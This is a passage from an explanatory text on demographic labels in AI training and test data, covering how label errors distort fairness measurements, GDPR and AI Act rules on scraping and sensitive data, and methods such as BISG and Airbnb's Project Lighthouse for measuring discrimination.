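Labelling errors also affect people who were not mislabelled, because developers use gender labels to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. Wrong labels usually make the system look fairer than it is.

Suppose that a face-recognition system fails for 1% of men and 10% of women, and that the test data contains equal numbers of each, but 10% of the gender labels have been swapped at random. The group labelled "men" is then nine-tenths men and one-tenth women, so its measured error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The rate for the group labelled "women" is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%. The measured gap is therefore 7.2 percentage points, although the true gap is 9. In general, if a share *p* of the labels is swapped at random in two equal groups, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2*p*). A developer who knows *p* can recover the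 true gap by dividing the measured gap by this factor, which here gives 7.2 / 0.8 = 9.

This correction fails when the groups differ in size. If only 10 people in 100 are women, swapping 10% of the labels moves nine men into the women's group and leaves nine women there. Half the people labelled "women" are then men, and the group's measured error rate falls to 5.5%. The problem is worse for smaller groups, so it matters most for trans and non-binary people.

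Real labelling errors are not random either. The women annotators mistake for men may well be the same women whose faces the system handles badly. If the system fails for 40% of them and 6.7% of other women, the average for women is still 10%. With equal groups again, the measured rates become 4.9% for people labelled as men and 6.1% for people labelled as women.

| Test data | Error, labelled "men" | Error, labelled "women" | Gap in points |
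|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% swapped at random | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.2 |
| The same, but only 10% of people are women | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.4 |
| Equal groups, mislabelled women fail most | 4.9% | 6.1% | 1.2 |

### Perceived or self-reported labels

All this assumes that one label is the true one. Even after a developer has decided to collect such labels, which label counts as true depends on the question being asked.

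Discrimination often depends on how people are perceived. A recruiter who prefers men reacts to an applicant's photograph and first name, and never sees their passport or survey answers. To find out whether a hiring program has learned this discrimination from past decisions, a researcher needs to know how the applicants came across. If recruiters favoured Okafor because they took Okafor for a man, the label "non-binary" would not explain why. Perceived labels are also the only practical choice for photographs of people researchers cannot contact.

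Annotators may not see a person as a recruiter would. CelebA's young labellers in China may judge a face differently from a personnel manager in Lyon, who would also notice the name and clothes that a cropped face leaves out. Researchers can narrow the difference by choosing annotators who resemble the people making the decisions, showing them the same material those people see, and recording every vote instead of only the majority label. FHIBE publishes each annotator's work separately, along with the age, pronouns and ancestry of those who agreed to disclose them.

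Xiang and colleagues argue for self-report because guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes, hurt people who are wrongly described and make the research less valid. People who fill in their own labels also know what the dataset contains about them. When a system is meant to recognise how people identify, only self-reported labels can reveal its mistakes. If annotators label trans men as women, a service that does the same will be scored as correct.

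But nobody can verify a self-reported label, and some people have good reason not to give one. Hutiri and Hoag warn that in certain countries a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination. Researchers also can't learn from a self-reported label how others treat someone. A dataset could hold self-reported labels and labels assigned by others in separate, clearly named columns, much as FHIBE does for visible traits. This would be the most informative option for testing, but it would require storing more sensitive information about each person.

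### What EU law requires of gender records

The GDPR requires personal data to be necessary and accurate, and the EU Court of Justice applied both requirements to gender records in early 2025.

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, lost, and went to court. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025), the Court of Justice held that a company does not need a customer's title to perform a contract for a train journey, because it can address the customer with a neutral greeting. SNCF also pointed to night-train carriages reserved for women, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to ask every passenger for a title.

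The company's other possible ground, legitimate interest, fails if the company did not tell customers what that interest was when it collected the data, or if it used more data than was strictly necessary, the Court ruled. It can also fail if customers' rights outweigh the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity. The case concerned a compulsory question, so it does not rule out an optional one. But many customer databases have a title column with no stronger justification than SNCF had, and a developer who turns "Madame" into "female" should first check whether the company was entitled to collect the title.

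*Deldits* (C-247/23, March 2025) concerned the accuracy of a gender entry in Hungary's asylum register. Hungary had granted an Iranian man refugee status because he was transgender, but registered him as female. The authority refused his request to correct the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The Court held that the authority must correct an inaccurate gender entry, and that it may ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of gender reassignment surgery. Whether an entry is accurate depends on the purpose of the record. The Court indicated that if the register's purpose was to identify the man, the entry should reflect the gender he lived in, not the one assigned at birth.

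On that reasoning, "F" could be accurate in a column headed "sex in passport" but inaccurate in one headed "gender". Similarly, the label "perceived as male by two of three annotators" may be accurate for Okafor's photograph even if Okafor is not male. The case concerned a public register, though, and the Court did not consider annotators' labels in training data. Calling a label "perceived" does not take it outside the GDPR, because a guess about an identifiable person is still personal data. Whether a guess about race is also special-category data is a separate question.

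Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, although software that infers them from faces may fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The ban does not cover programs that guess ethnicity from surnames, because names are not biometric data, or human annotators, because they are not AI systems.

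The same article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, developers may need such labels to keep a dataset from under-representing a group. Using a FairFace model to balance a photo collection by race would therefore normally be allowed, but a shop that used the same model to sort its customers by race would break the law. A developer who had no right to collect the photographs cannot rely on the exemption.

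## The legal grounds for collecting personal and sensitive data

A company that scrapes a CV needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 GDPR to copy personal data such as the person's name and job, or someone else's phone number. If the CV also reveals the person's trade union membership, the company needs an Article 9 exception as well to copy that information.

Four of the six grounds rarely apply to a private company that scrapes the web. The company has no contract with the people whose data it collects, no law requires it to collect the data, nobody's life depends on the collection, and the company isn't carrying out a public task. That leaves consent and legitimate interest. The EDPB discusses both in its July 2026 guidelines on web scraping. These are a consultation draft, so the wording may change, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

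### Why consent rarely works

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed, and given through a statement or a clear action. For special categories of data, it must also be explicit. A scraper has no relationship with the people whose pages it copies, and the EDPB thinks it most probably cannot identify them all and ask them beforehand.

Publishing personal data online is not consent to its collection. A person who puts a CV on an open website has not agreed to let others scrape it for any particular purpose, and some people don't know their data is online. The EDPB adds that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

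Even if a developer asked every website owner for consent to scrape their pages, the owners could not consent for other people whose data appears there. People may also withdraw consent at any time, which is hard to act on once a model has been trained on their data. Consent suits projects such as FHIBE, where a vendor deals with each participant.

### Legitimate interest

Article 6(1)(f) GDPR allows a controller to use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's, and the data subject's interests and rights do not override that interest. The data subject can object afterwards under Article 21, on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

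**Interest.** A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot or a fraud detection system as possible examples. Making money can also qualify, as the EU Court of Justice held in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22, October 2024), a case about a tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. Developers of general-purpose models may not yet know what people will use them for. The EDPB recommends that they instead state the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific, which most should be able to do.

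**Necessity.** The data must serve the purpose, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. The EDPB suggests narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic data as possible alternatives. A developer can always argue that these are less effective because less data makes a worse model, but must show that the personal data itself makes a difference. Training a language model requires sentences that people wrote, but rarely the phone numbers in them, which software can find by their format and remove. Apertus's developers trained it without data from sites that refused AI crawlers, so other developers will find it harder to argue that they need those sites.

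The controller then applies a balancing test, weighing its interest against the effects on the people concerned. The EDPB includes among these effects the loss of control over one's data and the risk that people censor themselves because a model might identify an anonymous writer. Location data, financial data and data about children weigh more heavily against the controller, as does indiscriminate, large-scale collection.

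People's reasonable expectations also matter, as the EDPB illustrates with two content-sharing platforms. The first is open to everybody, does not forbid scraping, and tells its users that others may scrape what they upload, so they can reasonably expect third parties to use their data to develop AI. The second blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development. Its users cannot reasonably expect such use, even if they uploaded the same things.

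Most of the web falls between these platforms. A typical small site neither refuses crawlers nor warns anyone about them. The examples also concern people who upload their own data, but Okafor uploaded nothing. They don't settle how to treat old material either. Someone who posted on a forum in 2009 could hardly have expected a language model to learn from it, and the EDPB accepts only that recent developments may have made people aware of such reuse.

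If the balance comes out against the controller, it can add safeguards and weigh again. It could leave out pages behind a login, for instance, or let people object before the collection starts. Two further examples show how much the EDPB expects:

| | Voice generator | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Many publicly available voice recordings | Only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public, without copyright material whose owners object |
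| Safeguards | None to protect the training data or limit malicious reuse | Limits on memorisation and on problematic output, help for people exercising their rights, a public list of sources |
| EDPB's view | Cannot rely on legitimate interest | Balancing test "may generally be considered as met" |

The two cases differ in so many respects that nobody can tell which safeguard is decisive. The text generator's developer is also unusually careful. A developer that trains on a filtered copy of Common Crawl cannot show that the people named on the pages published the content themselves. Often they did not, as when someone's CV lists referees.

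The EDPB says that safeguards count in the balancing test only if they go beyond what the law requires. But the draft lists some measures, such as excluding certain sources from collection, as both legal duties and extra safeguards. A developer that relies on these measures can't be sure they will count.

### When a fact counts as special-category data

Legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition in Article 9. How often the prohibition applies to scraping depends on how the courts treat sensitive facts that a page implies but does not state.

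*OT* (C-184/20, August 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers data that can disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

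Later judgments went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court held that revealed information can be special-category data whether or not it is correct and whether or not the controller intended to obtain it. On that reasoning, an annotator's guess at the race of an identifiable person is special-category data even if the guess is wrong. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for somebody else.

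The Court has not said how easily sensitive information must be deducible from other data for Article 9 to apply. It is easy to deduce that a union's branch treasurer is a union member. Lindqvist's surname suggests Swedish ancestry, but she could have acquired it by marriage. If every such hint counted, Article 9 would cover most surnames and wedding photographs, but few controllers treat them as sensitive data.

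Under the *Bundeskartellamt* judgment, the exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" applies only if that person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Lindqvist did this by putting her CV on her own open website. The exception does not cover a CV that she meant for one employer but a job board published, or a mention of her union work in a colleague's blog post. The unconscious child in CommonPool did not post the picture, though the parents or the hospital may have.

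The exception is also narrow. In *Schrems* (C-446/21, October 2024), a man had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this did not entitle Facebook's owner to use other data about his orientation obtained elsewhere.

### Sensitive data that the scraper never wanted

A scraper has to copy a page before any filter can check it, so it may already have collected someone's diagnosis by the time the filter runs. Even then, software can't reliably determine whether the patient or a neighbour wrote the text. The EDPB acknowledges that a controller often cannot know until afterwards whether it has collected special categories of data, and that it will probably collect some whatever precautions it takes.

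A strict reading of the law would make web-scale collection illegal. In *Bundeskartellamt* the Court also held that if a controller collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (C-136/17, September 2019) for a way around the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. The linked pages dealt with matters such as a connection with the Church of Scientology and a conviction for sexual offences. The Court did not exempt search engines from the prohibition, but it held that the prohibition applies to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to act when somebody asked it to remove a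 result, but it did not have to check every page before indexing it.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can apply to scraping for AI training if four conditions are met:

1. The activity has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. The controller collects special categories only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains such data, and so to prevent its collection.
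4. The controller does what is within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the data from spreading.

The fourth condition involves at least the following work:

| Stage | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out special categories, and exclude kinds of site that typically contain sensitive data |
| After collection, before training | Delete special categories as soon as it finds them, and when a data subject makes a plausible request |
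| During training | Prevent people from extracting such data from the model, test its resistance to attacks, and build output filters |
| After training | Monitor the output constantly, block any sensitive data that appears, and consider making the model "unlearn" it |

The controller must also be able to prove that the first three conditions apply and that its measures work. A developer that deliberately collects data on race or disability cannot use this route. If it collects the data to test for discrimination, it must rely on a separate exception in Article 4a of the AI Act.

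These demands go well beyond what the Court asked of Google. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne stayed closer to the original judgment in May 2025, when it refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It reasoned from *GC and Others* that the prohibition covers sensitive data about people other than a post's author only once the person concerned asks for removal; the EDPB wants filters in place before any such request.

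### Is a trained model like a search engine?

A search engine and a training scraper start in much the same way. Both copy billions of pages, and neither is designed to find information about anyone's illness or can check a page's contents before fetching it. The comparison also holds for the training dataset, because its maker can delete a row much as Google deletes a link.

The comparison with search engines gets weaker once training begins. When Google delists a page about someone, the link disappears from searches for that person's name and everything else stays as it was. A model has no such entry to delete, because its parameters result from all the training examples together. The EDPB says that with current technology, nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. An output filter can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's diagnosis, but the information may still be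 in the parameters. If the developer has published those parameters, other people can run the model without the filter, and the developer can no longer monitor its output.

A right that depends on people asking also works less well for training datasets. Anyone can look up their own name on Google, but hardly anybody can search a training dataset. Asking a chatbot about oneself is a poor substitute, since it may give a false answer or leave out what it has memorised.

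The Court was concerned that searching for a name on a search engine brings together scattered facts about a person. In the developers' favour, a training dataset that nobody searches by name does not do this, and neither will a model that has memorised nothing about Lindqvist. The intrusion then depends on how well the developer prevents memorisation. But the chatbots that people now use to look each other up do assemble these facts into profiles, sometimes without linking to the source.

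The EDPB does not explain which similarities are "relevant", so it is hard to predict who meets the first condition. Until the Court of Justice rules on AI training, a developer that relies on *GC and Others* takes a considerable legal risk.

### The data omnibus

EU lawmakers may replace the analogy with a written rule. The data omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has two clauses on AI. Article 88c would confirm that a controller can base the development and operation of AI on legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions, including a balancing test and an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in AI systems because removing it is not feasible.

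According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and its counterpart for the EU's own institutions said in a joint opinion in February 2026 that they saw no need for Article 88c, the clause on legitimate interest, and wanted the scope of the new exception clarified. The member states at first agreed about Article 88c and left it out of their draft of 15 April. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the clause was back six months later.

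The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The text is document ST 14756/2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes what it contains on AI:

- A new Article 88bis allows controllers to use personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest.
- Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply whichever legal ground the controller uses.
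- Special categories may be in the training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds them must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The position also has a clause on when pseudonymised data counts as personal. The Council seems to have proposed a weaker right to object than the Commission did, because objections under Article 21 are not unconditional.

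In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation". It argues that the text would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding, even for people who have never been their customers and for chats from decades ago. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the text as keeping the balancing test, because the test is part of Article 6(1)(f). If so, the company with the unprotected voice recordings would still fail it. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers concluded in a German law journal that the Commission's version essentially confirmed existing law.

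Cornelißen reads Article 88bis as mostly settling whether AI development can be a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest part of the test. noyb's worry is more plausible as a prediction about how authorities and courts will weigh the interests once the GDPR itself singles out AI. The exception for residual sensitive data would change more, since developers could rely on it instead of comparing themselves to Google. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, considers the exception unnecessary because it finds the present rules sufficient.

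Several governments objected too. In written comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, Latvia warned that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Bulgaria and Estonia made the same point, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, and to anonymise it.

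Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position in the end, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Germany's vote was hardly a defence of privacy, since the country had pressed to exempt certain companies from the GDPR altogether and complained that the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

Supporters of the omnibus argue mainly from cost and competitiveness. Thomas Byrne, a minister in the Irish government, which chaired the talks, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* complains of overlapping and often contradictory rules. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends adopting both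 of the Commission's AI clauses. A written rule would be easier to follow than an analogy with a case about Google. It is less clear whether it would help European companies in particular, since noyb expects the US corporations that already hold the most data to benefit most.

None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament can't negotiate with the Council until it adopts its own position, which it plans to do in February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said there could be no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. By early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, Ströbele Romero reports. Their committees' joint June draft largely kept the GDPR's safeguards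 for data subjects' rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### "Publicly available" information in the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act does not count "publicly available" information, which can include personal details on the open web, as personal information. The exemption covers government records and anything that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information passed on by someone the person shared it with, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. Virginia and most other states with general privacy laws have similar exemptions.

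If Lindqvist lived in California, a company could probably scrape the CV from her website without needing a legal ground, and she would have no right under the Act to make it delete the copy. The same would apply to her union role, because California normally treats union membership as sensitive, but not when it is publicly available. Okafor's phone number would probably be exempt too, unless Okafor had asked Lindqvist to give it only to employers.

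California's exemption for publicly available information has limits. A stolen medical photograph is not lawfully available, although a business needs only a reasonable basis for believing that it is. It's unclear what a company can reasonably believe about billions of pages that no one there has read. The exemption also excludes biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. Illinois's biometrics law requires written consent before a company computes a face template, and it has no general exemption for photographs on the open web. Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from scraped photographs, settled lawsuits under that law. The EU has no such exemption for published data either, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024.

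## Collecting sensitive attributes in order to test for discrimination

A recruitment agency that uses a program to rank CVs may have no record of its applicants' ethnicity. EU equality law still forbids it to put people of one ethnic origin at a disadvantage without good reason, even by accident. To find out whether the program does this, the agency would have to record data whose use Article 9 GDPR generally prohibits. The argument for letting it do so has three steps:

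1. Nobody can measure unequal error rates without knowing who belongs to which group.
2. Deleting an attribute does not stop a model from using it, because other information reveals it.
3. An organisation that has to prevent discrimination therefore needs the attribute.

### Measuring error rates by group

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist judged each person's skin type. They then sent the portraits to three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. The services made these shares of errors:

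| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's service had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Testing by gender alone would have shown an error rate of 10.7% for women, about half the rate for darker-skinned women. Testers therefore often need several attributes of the same person, and combining them makes the data more revealing.

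Such gaps persist. In December 2025 the UK government published a test by the National Physical Laboratory of the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

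Critics object that an error rate means little if the categories misdescribe people. Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects every blind applicant but only 5% of other applicants, and that blind people make up 5% of the applicants recorded as "disabled". The error rate for disabled applicants is then 9.75%, which looks like a moderate problem for the whole group and hides the total failure for blind applicants. Finer categories would expose the failure, but they produce small groups, for which error rates are uncertain. For example, two errors among 20 people give a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%.

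McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve argued in 2022 that groups also lose something when a company decides what membership means and what counts as unfair treatment. They want organisations to settle those questions before and during the collection of demographic data. That answers part of the objection, since disabled people could have told the tester to record blindness separately, but it doesn't help with small numbers.

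### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating CVs. The program was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers stopped it from penalising that word, but could not rule out that it would sort candidates by gender in other ways.

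Sometimes people cannot identify what in the data reveals a sensitive attribute. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors could not do this, and the researchers could not find any single feature that explained the models' performance.

A developer could try to delete every feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) consider this possible with a small dataset, but warn that the resulting model may be virtually useless. With a large dataset, they think it may be impossible to find all the correlated features in advance. Finding them also requires data on the attribute itself. For example, a developer needs data on ethnicity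 to calculate how strongly postcode correlates with it.

None of this proves that a given model discriminates. A model that could work out a patient's race from an X-ray may not use it when looking for pneumonia. But *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) points out that discrimination through linked attributes is hard to detect without the sensitive attribute itself. One example it gives is redlining, in which a lender or insurer refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods and so excludes the ethnic groups who live there. The tester needs the attribute only to compare results, and can keep it out of the data given to the model.

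### Whether the organisation itself should hold the data

*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the conflict a recruitment agency can face between non-discrimination law and data protection law. Such conflicts are common. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), McKane Andrus and three colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related areas. Many had no access to the demographic data they thought they needed, while others worked under laws that required them to collect it. For example, US lenders must record race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans.

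The need to test for discrimination doesn't by itself justify keeping a list of the agency's applicants' ethnicities. Such a list can leak, and some people will find it intrusive even if it never does. The promise under which people supplied the data may also be withdrawn while the list still exists. In 1942 the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau then helped the army locate Japanese Americans for internment. The tables it provided counted people by city block without naming anyone, so removing names would not have prevented the harm.

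In the 2023 article on which the Dutch text is based, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give arguments for and against an exception to the GDPR's ban. An exception would let organisations test their systems for discrimination, but a company could also use testing as a pretext for gathering sensitive data. They argue that any exception should include safeguards. Andrus and colleagues also do not think collecting more data is enough on its own. They ask how people can give meaningful consent, and whether private companies should infer anyone's race at all.

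A further objection to collecting sensitive attributes is that organisations may measure a gap between groups and not correct it. According to the *Guardian*, British police leaders learned of the bias in their face-search software in 2024 and raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

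Publishing test results seems to help. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which the original test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. The comparison is small, with three publicly criticised companies and two others, but it suggests that embarrassment did more to reduce errors than having a measurement available. *Gender Shades* also did not need data on any company's customers.

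### What the alternatives lose

A developer can test a system on a separate dataset of volunteers who state their own attributes, as in Sony's FHIBE, or of invented people. The recruitment agency could submit pairs of made-up CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This puts no real applicant at risk and directly shows how a name affects the program's score. It doesn't show how the program scores the agency's real applicants, whose schools, career breaks and addresses differ in ways the tester may not have thought of.

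**Guessing from name and address.** US regulators and researchers use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines how common each racial group is among people with a given surname and how each group is distributed across the country:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose that 60% of people with a particular surname are Black and 40% are white, and that an area is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 100,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black residents and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white residents. The probability that a person with this surname in this area is Black is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or about 27%.

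BISG needs no questionnaire, but it tends to count Black residents of mostly white areas as white. If lenders treat those residents better than other Black applicants, the estimated gap will be wrong even in a very large sample. BISG also depends on census tables of surnames by race, which most EU countries do not have. Article 9 would still apply, since it also covers guesses about a person's race.

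A third party, such as a university or statistics office, could hold the attributes, receive the agency's decisions and return only error rates for each group. The agency then never sees anyone's ethnicity. But it can't look at the individual cases behind a high error rate, and applicants have to trust a second organisation with their data.

**Encrypted or aggregated computation.** Each applicant could split the answer to "Do you belong to this group?" into two random-looking numbers. For "yes", which counts as 1, they might send 734 to the agency and −733 to an equality body. For "no", the two numbers would add up to 0. Neither recipient can work out the answer from its own number. To learn how many group members the program rejected, each recipient adds up its numbers for the rejected applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the count.

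This method protects people well as long as the two organisations do not pool their lists. However, they must decide in advance which totals to compute, and neither can check odd entries or explore an unexpected result. A total that covers only one rejected applicant would also disclose that person's answer.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

The rental platform Airbnb has used a combination of these methods since 2020 to find out whether US hosts turn away guests because of their race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, Project Lighthouse, which uses perceived race because hosts react to how they perceive guests.

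1. A data scientist counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software makes the counts less distinctive, so that every row matches at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 2, a guest with one acceptance and one rejection and a guest with one acceptance and two rejections would both get 1.5 rejections. A guest with 11 acceptances, whom nobody else resembles, would be dropped.
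3. The software gives each row a random number in place of the account number. It writes a separate file with the random numbers, first names and profile photos, and encrypts it so that only an outside research partner can open it. Airbnb does not keep the link between the random numbers and the accounts.
4. The partner's staff look at each name and photo and record a perceived race. Airbnb does not let them use software for this. They return only the random numbers and their answers, encrypted for Airbnb's anti-discrimination team.
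5. Airbnb's software joins the answers to the counts. If everyone in a group of matching rows has the same perceived race, it changes one answer at random, because otherwise anyone who knew that a guest was in the group would know the answer. It then removes the random numbers and deletes both exchanged files.
6. The team calculates the gap. The remaining data is deleted automatically after 30 days.

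Airbnb rejected BISG because its preliminary research found the method too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely. Basu and colleagues want the protection to stop anyone from learning the perceived race of many users with certainty, but they accept that someone might still improve a guess. A person interested in only a few users could look at their photos.

The random changes in step 5 add some label errors, and averaging makes the counts less precise. To measure the effect, Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. With *k* at 5 or 10, the smallest change in the gap that they could reliably detect grew by at most 0.25 percentage points, or 20%. With *k* at 100, it grew by 0.25 to 0.5 points. Larger samples can make up for this loss of sensitivity, but a small company may not have them.

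Airbnb now studies more than acceptance rates, and running a new simulation for every question would be slow. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each column from 0 to 1 by comparing it before and after step 2. In the small example, the correlation with the original data is 1.00 for acceptance counts and 0.58 for rejection counts. Calculating these scores does not require anyone's perceived race, so the team can check whether the data is good enough before asking the partner to label any photos.

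The first published results, for 2021, came from a random sample of 750,000 requests, as Fortune (2022) reported. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with 2023:

| Successful bookings | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

In between, Airbnb had let more guests book instantly without a host's approval and had made unanswered requests more prominent to hosts. It had also found that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews, which lowers the chance of a booking, and had made it easier for people travelling with the account holder to receive reviews.

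The comparison has no control group, and Airbnb credits the rise in bookings to several factors. The improvement is also smaller in relative terms. Guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking about 46% more often than guests perceived as white in 2021, and about 37% more often in 2023. Even so, Lighthouse shows that a large company can measure a racial gap, publish it and act on it without keeping a list of its users' races.

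### Article 4a of the AI Act

Project Lighthouse covers only the United States. In the EU, the partner's answers would be special-category data as long as someone could link them to a guest, and Airbnb would need an exception to Article 9 GDPR. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, contained an exception for testing AI systems for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader provision, Article 4a, before Article 10(5) had started to apply.

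| | Former Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems | Providers of high-risk systems, organisations that use them ("deployers"), and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six |
| Start | Planned for 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

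The AI Act classes programs that rank job applicants as high-risk. An agency that develops its own program is a provider, and one that buys a program and uses it is a deployer. Only the provider has a duty under the Act to look for bias, and that duty starts on 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices). Article 4a lets providers begin testing earlier. Everyone else may also test, but only for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

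An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the sensitive data, and the organisation protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy methods, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
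- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

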